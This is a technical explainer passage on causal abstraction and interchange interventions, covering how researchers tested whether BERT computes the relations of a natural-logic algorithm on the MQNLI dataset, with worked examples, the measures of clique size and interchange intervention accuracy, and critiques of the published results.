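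| VP | happily eats | eats | forward entailment |
| QP_Obj | happily eats some stale bread | eats some bread | forward entailment |
| NegP | happily eats some stale bread | does not eat some bread | alternation |
| NP_Subj | baker | angry baker | reverse entailment |
| top of the tree | the whole premise | the whole hypothesis | alternation |

At **NP_Obj**, the nouns are the same, and only the premise has an adjective. All stale bread is bread, but some bread is fresh, so stale bread is a strict subset of bread.

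**VP.** The verb "eats" stands for a set of pairs, each consisting of an eater and something eaten. "Happily eats" stands for a proper subset of those pairs, because some eating is not happy.

At **QP_Obj**, the phrases now stand for sets of individuals. Anyone who happily eats some stale bread eats some bread, but the reverse is not true, because a person may eat only fresh bread or eat without enjoying it. "Some" preserves forward entailment in both of its arguments, so COMP computes the same result from the two relations alone.

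**NegP.** Let A be the set of those who happily eat some stale bread, and B the set of those who eat some bread. "Does not" appears only in the hypothesis, so NegP compares A with everyone outside B. These two groups don't overlap, because A lies inside B. They also don't cover the universe, because someone who eats only fresh bread is in B but not in A, and so is in neither group. The relation is therefore alternation. The table of signatures that Geiger and colleagues published in 2019 swaps two entries for this case. It lists cover for forward entailment and alternation for reverse entailment, but the set definitions require the opposite.

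The relation at **NP_Subj** is reverse entailment, because the premise has "baker" and the hypothesis has "angry baker", and angry bakers are only some of the bakers.

If the hypothesis is true, some angry baker eats no bread, which contradicts the premise that every baker happily eats some stale bread. The two sentences therefore cannot both be true. They can both be false, for instance if all bakers eat fresh bread and never eat stale bread. The relation at the top of the tree is therefore alternation, and the label is contradiction.

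COMP has to reach this result without looking at the words. It has only the signature for every/some, reverse entailment between the subjects, and alternation between the predicates. The earlier table of joint signatures changes only the predicate, but the result for both changes follows in two steps. Let P be the predicate of the premise and Q that of the hypothesis:

1. "Every baker P" stands in forward entailment to "every angry baker P", because "every" reverses the relation in its first argument.
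2. "Every angry baker P" stands in alternation to "some angry baker Q", according to the every/some column.

The join of forward entailment and alternation is alternation. If the first step instead changed the quantifier as well as the noun phrase, it would produce "some angry baker P". The some/some signature would then turn the alternation between P and Q into independence, and the join would no longer show that the sentences contradict each other.

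MacCartney and Manning's original method wrongly labels this example neutral. The method has to join forward entailment with cover if the edit from "every" to "some" comes before the insertion of "does not", or alternation with forward entailment if the edit comes after. Either join leaves five relations possible.

### The algorithm reduced to one node

The experiments on BERT tested the intermediate nodes one at a time, which kept the search manageable. If each node had ten candidate sites in the network, there would be 10¹⁴ ways to assign sites to all 14 nodes together, but only 140 assignments to test one by one. Testing a single node required a version of the algorithm in which that node is the only intermediate result.

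They obtained it by marginalization, which removes a variable from a causal model by substituting its equation into every equation that uses it. In the addition algorithm with S = x + y and T = S + z, marginalizing S leaves T = x + y + z. The sum is still correct for every input, but it is no longer possible to intervene on S.

A single-node submodel is what remains after marginalizing every intermediate node except one. For NP_Obj, it consists of two equations:

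NP_Obj = f(the two object adjectives, the two object nouns)

label = g(NP_Obj, the other 14 words)

The function f has four possible results:

- equivalence, if the nouns are the same and the adjectives are the same or both missing
- forward entailment, if the nouns are the same and only the premise has an adjective
- reverse entailment, if the nouns are the same and only the hypothesis has an adjective
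- independence, in all other cases

The function g computes the rest of the tree in a single step. It does not take the object adjectives and nouns as inputs, because in the tree they can affect the label only through NP_Obj.

The submodel gives the same label as the full tree for every pair of sentences, and it still does after any intervention that sets NP_Obj to one of its four values. So it preserves everything the tree implies about how NP_Obj affects the label, including that two inputs with the same value of NP_Obj are interchangeable at that node.

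The submodel does not specify the order of the other steps, such as whether f compares the nouns before the adjectives or whether g computes QP_Obj and then NegP. A network that computed NP_Obj and then looked up the label in a table would also fit the submodel. Agreement between BERT and this submodel would therefore be evidence that BERT computes and uses the relation between the object noun phrases, but not that it follows the rest of the tree.

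### Other algorithms with the same labels

The full tree is one of several procedures that label every MQNLI pair correctly. The theorem prover that Geiger and colleagues used in 2019 starts from a separate formula for each sentence, so it does not need to compute a relation between "stale bread" and "bread".

Other procedures are much closer to the tree. "Does not eat some bread" means the same as "eats no bread", and "does not" similarly changes "every" to "not every", "no" to "some", and "not every" to "every". An algorithm could therefore first merge the negation with the object quantifier, then apply the result to VP and NP_Obj. In the baker example, it would compare "happily eats some stale bread" directly with "eats no bread" and find alternation, the value of NegP. It would then continue as before.

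This regrouped tree gives every pair the same label as the original tree. NP_Obj also has the same values and the same effect on the label in both trees, so finding it in BERT would not show which tree BERT follows. But the regrouped tree never computes QP_Obj, the relation between the predicates before negation, so a vector in BERT that behaved like QP_Obj would be evidence for the original tree.

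## Interchange interventions: testing whether BERT computes a given relation

A vector in BERT plays the role of NP_Obj if changing the vector affects BERT's answer in the same way that changing NP_Obj affects the algorithm's answer. NP_Obj is easy to change because it has only four possible values, but nobody knows in advance which 768 numbers in the vector would represent, say, reverse entailment. An interchange intervention therefore copies the numbers from BERT's run on another input for which the algorithm's NP_Obj is reverse entailment.

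### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* introduces interchange interventions with the example of a network that adds three digits x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network computes the sum in two steps, S = x + y and T = S + z, and stores S at some location L. The test uses a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6).

1. Run the algorithm on the source. S is 4 + 5 = 9.
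2. Run the algorithm on the base, but set S to 9. T is now 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.
3. Run the network on the source and record what it computes at L.
4. Run the network on the base, put the recorded value at L, and let the network compute the rest as usual.

If the hypothesis is correct, the network outputs 12. But 12 is weak evidence by itself, because each digit of this source is 3 higher than the matching digit of the base. A network that adds a different pair of digits first would also output 12. The source (4, 5, 9) separates these possibilities:

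| What the network keeps at L | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 18 |
| nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

The full test therefore combines every base with every source. Three digits allow 1,000 inputs, so there are a million swaps to run.

An appendix to the paper specifies a network of this kind with three hidden units. H1 and H3 both compute x + y, H2 passes on z, and the output is H1 + H2. A probe (a small classifier trained to read information off a network's internal values) would find the correct partial sum in H3, but the output does not depend on H3. A swap at H3 therefore leaves the answer at 6, while a swap at H1 changes it to 12. This is how the swap distinguishes information that the network uses from information that is merely present. The appendix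 pairs S with H3 and z with H1, which is probably a numbering mistake, since the network would fail the test with that pairing but passes when S is paired with H1 and z with H2.

### An earlier study of negation

The technique comes from a study published a year earlier, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020), which tested BERT on Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), a dataset of 2,678 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ in one noun, which is more general in one sentence than in the other. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers." Without "not", the entailment runs in the opposite direction.

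After training on SNLI, BERT seemed to ignore negation. It correctly labelled 94.4% of the pairs without "not", but only 2.2% of those with it. After further training on negated pairs, it correctly labelled 90.0% of negated test pairs whose nouns did not appear in that further training.

A simple algorithm solves MoNLI. It determines whether the relation between the two nouns is forward or reverse entailment, stores the result in a variable called *lexrel*, and reverses it if the sentences contain "not". To find out whether the retrained BERT does the same, the researchers considered 36 sites: the 12 layers above each of the CLS token, the premise's noun and the hypothesis's noun. They tried a random selection of swaps at each site and chose the most promising site, which was in the third layer above the hypothesis's noun. They then ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair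 of examples.

BERT's answers after the swaps did not always match the algorithm's, but the researchers found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples within which they always did. If the swaps had changed BERT's answers at random, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 examples would have been below 10⁻⁸. The largest group contained only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns, so it was not representative of the dataset.

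BERT may follow the algorithm on more examples than this. The researchers fully tested only one site, and BERT could store the relation in different places for different inputs. A whole vector may also be too coarse a unit to exchange. The researchers described their method as "not yet formally grounded", and the 2021 study aimed to supply the missing theory. It also used a harder task, MQNLI, in which the effect of changing one relation depends on the rest of the two sentences, whereas changing *lexrel* in MoNLI always reverses the answer.

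### The test for MQNLI

The single-node submodel for NP_Obj computes the label as g(NP_Obj, the other 14 words). For a base b and a source s, let R(s) be the relation that the algorithm finds at NP_Obj in the source, let w(b) be the other 14 words of the base, and let v(s) be BERT's vector at site L for the source. The hypothesis that BERT keeps NP_Obj at L is then an equation that should hold for every b and s:

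g(R(s), w(b)) = BERT(b, L ← v(s))

The left side is the submodel's answer for the base when the relation comes from the source. The right side is BERT's answer for the base when v(s) replaces the base's vector at L. The tests for the other 13 nodes have the same form.

A pair (b, s) is successful if it satisfies this equation. It is impactful if the swap changes the algorithm's answer for the base:

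g(R(s), w(b)) ≠ g(R(b), w(b))

The earlier sentences about bakers can serve as the base:

- Premise: every baker happily eats some stale bread.
- Hypothesis: some angry baker does not eat some bread.

The label is contradiction, and the relation between "stale bread" and "bread" is forward entailment. Now take this source:

- Premise: every professor admits some idea.
- Hypothesis: every baker admits some odd idea.

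"Idea" is more general than "odd idea", a relation called reverse entailment. After the swap, the algorithm treats the base as if the premise's object phrase were more general than the hypothesis's, as in "every baker happily eats some bread" and "some angry baker does not eat some stale bread". These sentences do not contradict each other, because both are true if all bakers happily eat fresh bread and never eat stale bread. The premise does not entail the hypothesis either, because the bakers might all eat stale bread too. The correct answer therefore changes from contradiction to neutral, which makes the pair impactful. The pair is also successful if BERT's answer changes in the same way, even though the new vector comes from sentences about ideas.

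If the source instead has "idea" in both sentences, the relation is equivalence. With this relation, the base should get the same label as "every baker happily eats some bread" and "some angry baker does not eat some bread", which still contradict each other. The source and base are therefore not an impactful pair, and BERT should keep its original answer.

The order of the two examples matters. With the professors as the base and the bread-eating bakers as the source, the relation changes from reverse to forward entailment, but the answer stays neutral. The premise is about professors and the hypothesis is about bakers, so neither sentence determines whether the other is true.

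Pairs without an impact still test whether BERT's answer stays the same, as it should, when BERT receives a vector from unrelated sentences. But if BERT labels the base correctly, a site with no influence on the answer would pass all of these tests and fail every test that uses an impactful pair.

No single base can identify the relation at a site. The base about stale bread gives the same answer for equivalence and forward entailment. A base with "no baker eats some bread" as both premise and hypothesis tells them apart, because "no baker eats some stale bread" does not entail "no baker eats some bread". Between them, the two bases give each of the four relations its own combination of correct answers:

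| Relation from the source | Example phrases in the source | Answer for the stale-bread base | Answer for the "no baker" base |
|---|---|---|---|
| equivalence | idea, idea | contradiction | entailment |
| forward entailment | odd idea, idea | contradiction | neutral |
| reverse entailment | idea, odd idea | neutral | entailment |
| independence | idea, book | neutral | neutral |

Success on many pairs is hard to achieve, so a failed swap is evidence against one particular site and does not show that BERT never computes the relation. The swap replaces all 768 numbers at the site, so it also removes any other information the vector carries, such as which verb the base contains. If BERT needs that information, its answer may be wrong. The other columns of the grid still represent "stale bread" and "bread", so the swap may have no effect if later layers work out the relation again from them,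 or if BERT keeps a second copy of it.

### Constructive abstraction

The theory behind the test comes from general work on causal models. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, defined increasingly strict conditions under which one causal model is a simplification of another. The strictest is constructive abstraction, which *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls perhaps the paradigmatic notion in this field.

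To show that a high-level model is a constructive abstraction of a low-level model, one first assigns each high-level variable its own set of low-level variables. These sets must not overlap, and some low-level variables may remain unassigned. For each set, a function translates the values of the low-level variables into a value of the high-level variable. Together these functions form a map τ from states of the low-level model to states of the high-level model. The map τ also determines which high-level intervention ω(i) corresponds to a low-level intervention i. The two models must then agree for every allowed intervention:

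τ(result of i in the low-level model) = result of ω(i) in the high-level model

Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the simple model.

This condition limits what a simplification can leave out. Beckers and Halpern point out that one should not merge three variables into their sum if two settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. Similarly, all the vectors that represent reverse entailment in BERT must have the same effect on its answer, whether they come from sentences about bread or about ideas.

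The condition also depends on which interventions are allowed. Beckers and Halpern describe an election with 99 voters in three groups, where the high-level model keeps only each group's vote total and the winner. Making voter 3 vote yes has no clear counterpart in that model because it fixes a single vote rather than a group's total. They therefore allow interventions on the campaign's two advertisements but not on individual voters. The proof for BERT needs the same kind of restriction.

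### What follows if every swap succeeds

In the appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues prove that if every pair of MQNLI examples is successful at a site, the single-node submodel is a constructive abstraction of the network. For NP_Obj, they match the two models as follows:

| Variable in the submodel | Counterpart in BERT | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| each of the 18 words | the input vectors of its tokens | the word with those tokens |
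| NP_Obj | the vector at site L | the relation in the example that produced the vector |
| label | the three output scores | the label with the highest score |

All other vectors in BERT remain unassigned.

The translation at L needs the most care. For each MQNLI example e, BERT produces a vector v(e) at L, and the algorithm computes a relation R(e). The translation Q assigns this relation to that vector:

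Q(v(e)) = R(e)

Q is defined only for vectors that some example produces. Doubling a recorded vector, or averaging two of them, would usually give a vector that stands for no relation. The proof therefore allows only interventions that fix all 18 words and, if they change L, insert a vector from some MQNLI example. This departs from the original theory, in which Beckers and Halpern required translations to cover every possible value, as Geiger and colleagues note in their later paper *Causal Abstraction*.

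The later paper also warns that Q may be impossible to construct, because two examples could produce the same vector even though the algorithm assigns them different relations. In that case the abstraction does not hold. For NP_Obj, success on all pairs rules this out, because identical vectors would give identical answers for every base, but the correct answers for any two relations differ for at least one of the stale-bread and "no baker" bases.

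Three conditions remain to be checked:

1. Every combination of words, relation and label in the submodel must be the translation of some state of BERT. This holds because MQNLI contains examples of all four relations.
2. Every allowed intervention on the submodel must have a counterpart in BERT. To set the words, one enters them as input. To set the relation, one inserts a vector from an example that has it.
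3. Matching interventions must have matching results. An intervention that sets the relation amounts to a swap, and all swaps succeed by assumption. If only the words are set, BERT has to give the correct label. This also follows from the assumption, because the pairs include each example with itself. Such a swap changes nothing in either model, so it succeeds only if BERT labels the example correctly.

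The argument is short because the swaps already cover almost everything the definition requires. It only needs to show that no other allowed intervention could reveal a difference between BERT and the submodel.

### Partial success

BERT does not satisfy the proof's assumption, because it mislabelled 11.5% of the test examples, and an interchange intervention fails when any of these serves as both base and source. No one could check the assumption by brute force either, since more than 10²⁶ examples form more than 10⁵² ordered pairs.

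Constructive abstraction has no degrees. In the terms of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), a single failed swap is a counterexample. Even a network that makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs can fail in this way. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that computes "x and y", with 1 for true and 0 for false:

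h₁ = 0.45x + 0.05y
h₂ = 0.05x + 0.5y

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, which gives the correct answer for all four inputs. The matching algorithm copies x into one variable and y into another, then combines them. Suppose the base is (false, true), and h₁ comes from the source (true, false). Both of the algorithm's variables are now "true", so it outputs "true". In the network, h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.5, which add up to 0.95, so it outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps at h₁ and h₂ fail.

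This network comes very close to the algorithm but still does not meet the definition, and neither would a version of BERT that passed all but one of its swaps. To describe such cases, Geiger and colleagues looked for the largest set of examples on which all swaps succeed, and in later work they reported the share of successful swaps.

### Several nodes at once

The proof also covers only one node at a time. In the addition example, the 2021 paper treats the copied value of z as a second intermediate variable with its own location, and states that testing the two locations separately is enough. That is correct if the output depends only on those two locations. But a network that can also compare both locations with the original inputs could add the two stored values when at least one of them matches the inputs, and output 0 when neither does. It would pass every test that swaps the value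 at one location, but fail when both values changed together.

Information in BERT can bypass a given site by many routes, so separate results for NP_Obj and VP would not show that the two work together as they do in the tree. A joint test would take the NP_Obj vector from one source and the VP vector from another, and insert both into the same base. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* and Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* later define interchange interventions in a way that allows several sources.

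The 2021 experiments on BERT changed one site at a time and compared only the final labels. They did not test whether a new value at NP_Obj leads to the right value at QP_Obj and then at NegP. Even perfect results for all 14 nodes would therefore not have shown whether BERT combines the relations in the composition tree's order.

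## Two measures of partial success: largest clique and interchange intervention accuracy

For sites where only some swaps succeed, the main measure in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* is clique size, which is based on the largest set of examples among which every swap succeeds. Geiger and colleagues formally defined a second measure, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2022) as the share of all swaps that succeed. The same site can look very different on the two measures.

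### The largest clique

The 2021 procedure starts with 1,000 examples that BERT labels correctly. For a given node of the algorithm and a given site in BERT, the researchers paired every example as a base with every example as a source, giving a million ordered pairs. They then built a graph in which each example is a point and an edge joins two examples if the swap between them succeeds in both directions. A clique is a set of points in which every two are joined, and clique size is the number of examples in the largest clique that contains at least one impactful pair.

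Within a clique, BERT and the single-node submodel agree on every swap. The proof about constructive abstraction then applies to these examples alone, as long as no two examples with different relations produce the same vector. So the measure identifies a part of the data on which the algorithm describes BERT exactly.

A percentage of successful swaps has no such clear meaning. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether a 70% success rate would mean that the algorithm is a mostly correct description of the network or a completely misleading one. They describe the search for the largest subset as an early attempt to avoid this problem.

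Restricting the sample to examples that BERT labels correctly raises the percentages slightly. A mislabelled example fails the swap with itself, so it can't belong to a clique, but including it would make the sample larger. At BERT's test accuracy of 88.5%, it takes about 1,130 examples to find 1,000 correct ones. A clique of 100 examples is 10% of the 1,000 but 8.8% of the 1,130.

### What one impactful pair guarantees

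An inert site, one that has no influence on the answer, fails only the impactful swaps as long as BERT labels the bases correctly.

This alone would produce large cliques if they did not have to contain an impactful pair. NP_Obj has four possible values, so at least 250 of any 1,000 examples must share one of them. Swaps among those 250 never change the algorithm's answer, so an inert site would have a clique of at least 25% of the sample. For the verb node V, which has two possible values, the clique would be at least 50%. Requiring an impactful pair reduces an inert site's score to zero. Geiger and colleagues introduced this requirement in their 2020 study of negation because a set of examples with only one relation cannot show that the vectors affect the answer.

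A single impactful pair rules out inert sites but not much else. Consider five examples:

| | Premise | Hypothesis | NP_Obj | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | every baker happily eats some stale bread | some angry baker does not eat some bread | forward entailment | contradiction |
| B | every professor admits some idea | every baker admits some odd idea | reverse entailment | neutral |
| C | every professor admits some odd idea | every baker admits some idea | forward entailment | neutral |
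| D | every professor admits some idea | every baker admits some idea | equivalence | neutral |
| E | every professor admits some book | every baker admits some book | equivalence | neutral |

The next table gives the algorithm's answer after each swap at NP_Obj.

| Base | Source A | Source B | Source C | Source D | Source E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | contradiction | **neutral** | contradiction | contradiction | contradiction |
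| B | neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral |
| C | neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral |
| D | neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral |
| E | neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral |

If BERT gives all 25 answers, the graph has all ten possible edges, so the five examples form a clique. Only the swap from B into A is impactful. B's vector changes BERT's answer from "contradiction" to "neutral", which shows that the site affects the answer.

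But the site may encode only whether the hypothesis has an adjective before its object, rather than the relation between the object noun phrases. Only B's hypothesis has one, so BERT could pass all 25 swaps without comparing the two phrases. A sixth example with "idea" in the premise and "book" in the hypothesis would reveal this. Its relation is independence, so swapping its value into A should change the answer to "neutral", but BERT would still answer "contradiction" because "book" has no adjective.

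A large clique is more convincing if it contains many impactful pairs and every possible relation. The 2021 paper also reports how often impactful swaps succeed at each site, which clique size alone does not show.

### Finding a clique, and finding one by chance

No known method finds the largest clique quickly in every graph, because the problem is NP-complete. The 2021 paper does not explain how it searched for cliques. In 2020, Geiger and colleagues used a greedy procedure with two stages:

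1. Remove the example with the fewest impactful edges, and repeat until every remaining example has at least α of them.
2. Remove the example with the fewest edges of any kind, and repeat until only a clique is left.

They tried values of α from 1 to 10 and kept the best result. Their appendix reverses the first stage's stopping rule, apparently by mistake. The first stage favors examples with several impactful edges, so it is stricter than the definition, which requires only one impactful pair.

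Every set found this way is a real clique, but the graph may contain a larger one, so the 2020 clique sizes are lower bounds. The 2021 results are also lower bounds if they come from a similar shortcut.

To judge whether a clique could arise by chance, the researchers compared it with a random graph. If each pair among n examples has an edge with probability p, independently of the others, the expected number of cliques with k examples is

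E(k) = C(n, k) × p^(k(k−1)/2)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples, and the second factor is the probability that all k(k−1)/2 pairs among them have an edge. The formula in the 2020 paper is missing a minus sign in the exponent, but the conclusion drawn from it is correct.

Suppose each swap made BERT choose one of MQNLI's three labels at random. A swap would succeed with probability 1/3, and an edge, which needs two successes, would have probability 1/9. The largest clique among 1,000 examples would contain only about six, so random answers can't explain a clique of 100. A site that rarely affects the answer is a more serious alternative explanation, because most of its swaps succeed for the wrong reason.

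### Interchange intervention accuracy

In the notation used for the swaps on BERT, the definition is

IIA = (number of pairs (b, s) for which g(R(s), w(b)) = BERT(b, L ← v(s))) / (number of pairs (b, s))

The formula for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) covers every possible pair of base and source inputs, but researchers usually estimate IIA from a random sample of pairs. Constructive abstraction requires an IIA of 100%. Geiger and colleagues argue that below this level, the higher the IIA, the more justified researchers are in reasoning about the algorithm instead of the network.

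They illustrate the measure with the small "x and y" network described earlier, which labels every input correctly but fails some swaps. The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. The table shows h₁ + h₂ when h₁ comes from the source and h₂ from the base. Inputs list x, then y, with T for true and F for false. The four cells where the algorithm outputs "true" are in bold.

| Base | Source FF | Source FT | Source TF | Source TT |
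|---|---|---|---|---|
| FF | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| FT | 0.50 | 0.55 | **0.95** | **1.00** |
| TF | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| TT | 0.55 | 0.60 | **1.00** | **1.05** |

Only the last of the four is greater than 1, so three swaps fail. Three more fail at h₂. In total, 26 of the 32 swaps succeed, which gives an IIA of 81.25%.

That score is less impressive than it looks, because only eight of the 32 swaps are impactful and two inert sites would reach 75% by passing the other 24. The network passes the four impactful swaps that should change "true" to "false" and fails the four that should change "false" to "true". The failures come from narrow margins, and a single training step on one failed swap raised IIA to 100%. At each site, the largest clique consists of FF and TT, half of the inputs.

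The same problem arises in larger networks. If I is the share of swaps that are impactful, then

IIA = (1 − I) × success rate on the other swaps + I × success rate on impactful swaps

An inert site has an IIA of 1 − I if the network labels every base correctly. For example, if 20% of swaps are impactful (I = 0.2), an inert site has an IIA of 80%. A site that passes 60% of the impactful swaps and 90% of the others has an IIA of 84%, only four points higher, although it clearly carries some of the right information. Readers therefore need to know I to interpret an IIA of 84%.

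An image task from the same paper, MNIST Pointer-Value Retrieval, shows how high this baseline can be. Each input is a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit is a pointer that determines which of the other three is the answer, and it selects the top-right digit if it is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Replacing the top-right digit therefore changes the answer only if the pointer selects it and the new digit is different. If the digits are evenly distributed, an inert site for the top-right digit would pass 64% of swaps.

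IIA also depends on which inputs the researchers use. An ordinarily trained network had an IIA of 88.80% on training data for this task but 20.60% on test data, which had digits in positions where they never appeared during training. It answered 99.10% of the training examples and none of the test examples correctly.

### The same accuracy with different cliques

The IIA at a site gives little information about the size of its largest clique, because how a failed swap affects that size depends on which other swaps fail. The next table shows three ways in which about 5% of the swaps among 1,000 examples could fail. It assumes that each clique contains an impactful pair.

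| Pattern of failures | IIA | Largest clique |
|---|---|---|
| 25 examples fail with every other example, and all other swaps succeed | about 95% | 975 examples (97.5%) |
| each swap fails independently with probability 5% | about 95% | about 70 examples (7%) |
| the examples fall into ten groups of 100, and every two examples in the same group fail in one direction | about 95% | 10 examples (1%) |

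In the first case, the algorithm describes the network exactly on almost all the examples. The result in the second case follows from the random-graph formula, with p = 0.95² = 0.9025 because an edge needs two successful swaps. The expected number of cliques of 70 examples is about 18, but for cliques of 71 it is about 0.2. In the third case, a clique can contain at most one example from each group.

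Clique size also depends on how many examples the researchers sample. If failures are independent and 5% of swaps fail, the largest clique contains about 35 of 100 examples, 70 of 1,000, or 108 of 10,000. The clique's share of the sample falls from 35% to 7% to 1%, while IIA remains 95%. If the failures instead come from 2.5% of the examples, each of which fails with all others, the clique makes up 97.5% of the sample at every size. Clique percentages are therefore comparable only between samples of the same size, and they do not estimate the share of all MQNLI examples on which BERT follows the algorithm.

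Clique size also does not determine IIA. The largest clique in the 2020 study of negation had 98 of 2,678 examples, or 3.7%. A clique of this size could arise if about 4% of swaps failed at random, or if the network followed the algorithm only on those 98 examples and nearly all other swaps failed. Random failures are an unlikely explanation here because the clique was concentrated on a few of the dataset's nouns.

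### Combining several causal models

If one swap fails among 1,000 examples and all others succeed, the largest clique still contains 999 examples. Pîslar and colleagues call the largest-subset measure "too rigid" because a single failed swap counts as total failure, which is true of constructive abstraction but overstated for clique size. The measure becomes too strict when many failures are spread across the examples, as in the case where a failure rate of 5% leaves a clique of about 70.

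Their alternative is to use several causal models and assign each one the inputs it describes well. They tested this on GPT-2 small, which they fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They considered seven simple models, each with one intermediate value: X, Y, Z, X + Y, Y + Z, X + Z, or the complete sum. The model with only the complete sum is trivial because it doesn't describe how the network computes the answer.

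The researchers exchanged a learned set of 256 directions across a whole layer, rather than the vector at one token position. They could locate X, Y and Z separately up to layer 4, but only the complete sum by layer 11. In the layers between, IIA changed gradually, and no model except the trivial one was fully accurate. X + Y did better than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes tokens from left to right and can use X, but not Z, when it processes Y.

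This gradual change suggested that the network might handle different inputs differently at the same layer. A combined model can represent this by, for example, using X + Y as its intermediate value for some inputs and Y + Z for others, and using the trivial model for the rest.

To assign the inputs, Pîslar and colleagues built an evaluation graph for each model. The 1,000 possible inputs are the points, and the edge between two inputs has a weight of 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one succeeds, and 0 if neither does. The average weight within a set of inputs is the IIA for swaps between different members of the set. The procedure then works as follows:

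1. Choose a minimum IIA, called the faithfulness threshold.
2. For each nontrivial model, sort the unassigned inputs by the total weight of their edges. Add them to a set in that order as long as the average weight stays at or above the threshold.
3. Assign the largest of these sets to its model, remove those inputs from all the graphs, and repeat.
4. Assign any inputs that remain to the trivial model.

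The strength of the hypothesis is the share of inputs assigned to nontrivial models. With one nontrivial model and a threshold of 100%, the assigned set must be a clique. Lower thresholds allow some failures, so the method makes the trade-off between coverage and accuracy explicit.

On the addition task, combined models covered more inputs than their individual parts at layer 7 when the threshold was between 90% and 100%. At 80%, the difference disappeared.

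The second task was to evaluate logical expressions with two variables, X and Y, joined by "and" or "or". Any combination of X, Y, and the whole expression could be negated, which gives 64 inputs. At layer 10 and a threshold of 100%, one group of individual models covered at most 50% of the inputs, while a combined model covered 75%. Combinations of this kind included X with X′, the value of X after any negation directly in front of it. Another combination covered 88%, although neither of its parts reached 50%.

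The 50% and 75% results are weak evidence because the procedure does not require impactful pairs. In half of the 64 inputs, X has no effect on the answer because it is joined by "and" to something false or by "or" to something true. Directions with no influence on GPT-2's answer would pass every swap among these 32 inputs, so a model for X could cover 50% of the inputs. In 16 of the other inputs, X′ is true, so swapping X′ among them also changes nothing. Assigning these 16 to the second model brings the total to 75%.

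The directions did have some effect, however. Inert directions would pass only about 75% of swaps over all 64 inputs, whereas every model reached the 80% threshold with full coverage. Inert directions also could not have produced the 88% result, because two models with inert directions can cover at most 75% of the inputs at a threshold of 100%.

Pîslar and colleagues did not apply their method to BERT, but on MQNLI it could test whether the examples outside a node's largest clique fit a different algorithm. For instance, BERT might compute QP_Obj for some examples and merge the negation with the object quantifier for others. A clique for QP_Obj could capture only the first group, and IIA would average over both.

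## Which relations were located in BERT, and where

To locate a node of the algorithm in BERT, the researchers ran swaps at candidate sites. They kept the site with the largest clique, meaning the largest set of examples on which BERT and the algorithm agreed after every swap, and used the clique's size as the node's score. The relation between the two object noun phrases stood out, and its best site was in the fourth of BERT's 12 layers.

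### The search for sites

An MQNLI input has 27 tokens. Each of its two sentences has 12, because the quantifiers and the negation take two tokens each, and the other three are CLS and two separators. The researchers searched 11 of BERT's 12 layers, leaving out the last because only its CLS vector affects the answer. This gives a grid of 297 sites.

For each node, they tried only columns chosen by hand, the ones above CLS, the separators and the words the node depends on. NP_Obj depends on an adjective and a noun in each sentence, so it had about 70 candidate sites, roughly a quarter of the grid.

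Restricting the search to chosen sites reduced the computing time. Every site required a million swaps, and testing one node in one layer took 1.15 hours on average. Testing all 14 nodes in 11 layers took 154 experiments, or about 177 hours of computing. But BERT could store the relation between "stale bread" and "bread" above the verb or a quantifier, and the search for NP_Obj did not cover those positions. A low score therefore means only that the chosen sites did not match the node well.

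Later work has not removed this limitation for MQNLI. Zur fine-tunes GPT-2 on a tiny version of the task in a notebook, but also looks for only one node, NegP, and only in layer 10. The intervention exchanges 128 learned directions of a vector instead of the whole vector. According to Zur, searching efficiently for all the nodes of a nested algorithm is an open problem.

### The scores

The table gives the clique sizes that *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* reports, as percentages of 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly.

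| Node | What it compares | BERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP_Obj | object noun phrases | 38.3 | at most 2.5 |
| Neg | "does not" or its absence | 21.4 | at most 2.5 |
| Adj_Obj | object adjectives | 14.1 | at most 2.5 |
| Q_Subj | subject quantifiers | 13.1 | at most 2.5 |
| all other nodes in the results table | other words and phrases | 5.5 to 11.8 | at most 2.5 |

NP_Obj is the only phrase among the top four. The other three, Neg, Adj_Obj and Q_Subj, each compare a single pair of words, and at Neg and Q_Subj the algorithm does not simplify its input. A good match for these three shows that BERT keeps usable information about the two words at one site, but it is little evidence of how BERT combines words into phrases. The other phrases in the table, NP_Subj, VP and NegP, all scored below 12%. The low score for NP_Subj is the most surprising, because the algorithm computes it by the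 same rule as NP_Obj.

The results table omits QP_Obj, the relation between the predicates before negation, even though this node would distinguish the original tree from the regrouped one that merges the negation with the object quantifier. The appendix does include heatmaps of the swap and probe results for QP_Obj at each site. The researchers report that, across all their heatmaps, probes can generally read a relation at many sites, while swaps identify only a few. They do not discuss the clique size for QP_Obj in the text.

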